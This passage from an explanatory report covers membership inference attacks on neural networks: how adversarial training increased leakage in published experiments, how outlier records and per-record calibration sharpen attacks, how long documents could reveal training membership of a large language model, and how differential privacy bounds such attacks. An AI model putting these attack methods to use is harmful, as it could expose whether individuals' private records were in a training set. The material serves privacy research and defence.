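| Adversarial, with a penalty on the size of changes | 9.9 | 14.6 | 34.3 |
| Adversarial, with a penalty on changes in output | 11.5 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

With standard adversarial training, the network still labelled 96 per cent of training images correctly under attack, but only 47 per cent of test images. An attacker could therefore alter a candidate image and guess that it was in the training data if the network still labelled it correctly. By the formula of Yeom and colleagues, this rule would have an advantage of 49.5 points, close to the 51.3 points that the best membership attack achieved. The rule would give no advantage on the ordinary network, which mislabelled every image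 under attack.

Song and colleagues also explain the leakage through sensitivity, which is how much the model's output for a record depends on whether that record was in the training data. Adversarial training has to get the label right throughout a region around each training image, so each image has more influence on the decision boundary.

The increase was smaller on their other two datasets. The best advantage rose from 11.7 to 37.7 points on a collection of faces and from 14.2 to 29.0 on Fashion-MNIST. For defences that use mathematical guarantees during training, the advantage on the faces increased up to 4.5-fold. The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the tested images, so a real attacker might do slightly worse.

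These findings are a problem for a single instability score like the one in the patent. Adversarially trained networks usually make few errors under noise, so they would score as safe. They tend to be safer against evasion, but the networks in this study were easier targets for membership inference. The patent's small networks had their smallest accuracy gap after adversarial training, whereas the gap in this study more than doubled, so the effect of adversarial training on ordinary overfitting also seems to vary.

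A model's average stability cannot show how much it leaks about its training data, because the attacker needs a difference in stability between training records and comparable new ones. In the patent's test of membership inference, wobbliness separated training from test data at one noise level (σ = 0.05), but the differences were small at higher and lower levels. The inventors conclude that wobbliness can be used for membership inference, but they give no success rate.

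The conflict between robustness and privacy may therefore not be inevitable. If the networks resisted attacks as well on new images as on training images, the rule based on accuracy under attack would offer no advantage. Other attacks that reveal training data might still work, as the dishonest supplier's did.

### The few records most at risk

The average gap between training and test accuracy can be tiny even if a model fully reveals whether some people's records were in its training data. Suppose one record in 1,000 is unusual, such as that of a patient with a rare combination of symptoms. The model labels 95 per cent of ordinary records correctly whether or not it trained on them, but it labels unusual records correctly if it trained on them and incorrectly if it didn't. The gap is then 0.1 percentage points, and the simplest attack has an average advantage of 0.001. Yet anyone who knows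 that a record is unusual can tell with certainty whether it was in the training data.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues looked for such records by comparing the features that a similar network computed for each image. They called an image an outlier if few others had similar features. Targeting outliers made the attack more precise on all networks except those trained with differential privacy or a very strong penalty on large weights.

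An attack can also be a serious threat even when its average accuracy is low. Suppose an attack flags 1 per cent of members and 0.01 per cent of non-members. With 100,000 of each, it flags 1,000 members and 10 non-members, so 99 per cent of the records it flags are members. But if it labels every other record a non-member, its overall accuracy is only 50.5 per cent. The simplest attack in the earlier example was more accurate overall, at 57.5 per cent, although nearly half the records it flagged were non-members. *OSLO* (2024) points out that existing label-only attacks struggled to find many members while flagging few non-members.

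Part of the difficulty is that the attacker uses the same stability cut-off for every record. A typical photograph might lie 2.0 from the boundary if the model trained on it and 1.9 if it did not. For an unusual photograph, the distances might be 0.8 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 1.5, the attacker calls the first photograph a member and the second a non-member whether or not the model trained on them, even though training made the second one eight times as stable. A better attack would compare each record's stability with how stable it would be if the model had not trained on it. The attacker could estimate this by training similar models with and without the record.

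That would be very expensive for a large language model, but a long document helps the attacker by providing many predictions to test. Suppose a model correctly predicts 51 per cent of the words in its training documents and 50 per cent in new ones. One word reveals almost nothing about whether a document was in the training data, but in a document of 10,000 words, the expected number of correct predictions is 5,100 if it was and 5,000 if it was not. The standard deviation would be about 50 if the predictions were independent, and a cut-off at 5,050 would then classify 84 per cent of documents correctly.

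Real documents would be harder to classify. Errors within a document tend to occur together, and a standard contract is far easier to predict than a poem, whether or not the model trained on either. The attacker therefore needs to know how well a model that had never seen the document would predict it. Quotations and near-copies elsewhere in the training data make this harder still, since they can make a document predictable even if it was not included.

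Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, so it protects unusual records as well as typical ones. A parameter ε sets the limit, and Yeom and colleagues prove that no membership attacker can have an advantage above e^ε − 1. For ε = 0.1, this bound is about 0.105. When ε is above about 0.69, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1, the largest advantage possible.

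In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Choquette-Choo and colleagues, networks trained with differential privacy matched the test accuracy of an undefended network only when ε was above 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. Stricter settings reduced leakage but greatly lowered accuracy. The best compromise was to train the network first on other, non-private images and then on the private ones with differential privacy, which reduced leakage with little loss of accuracy.
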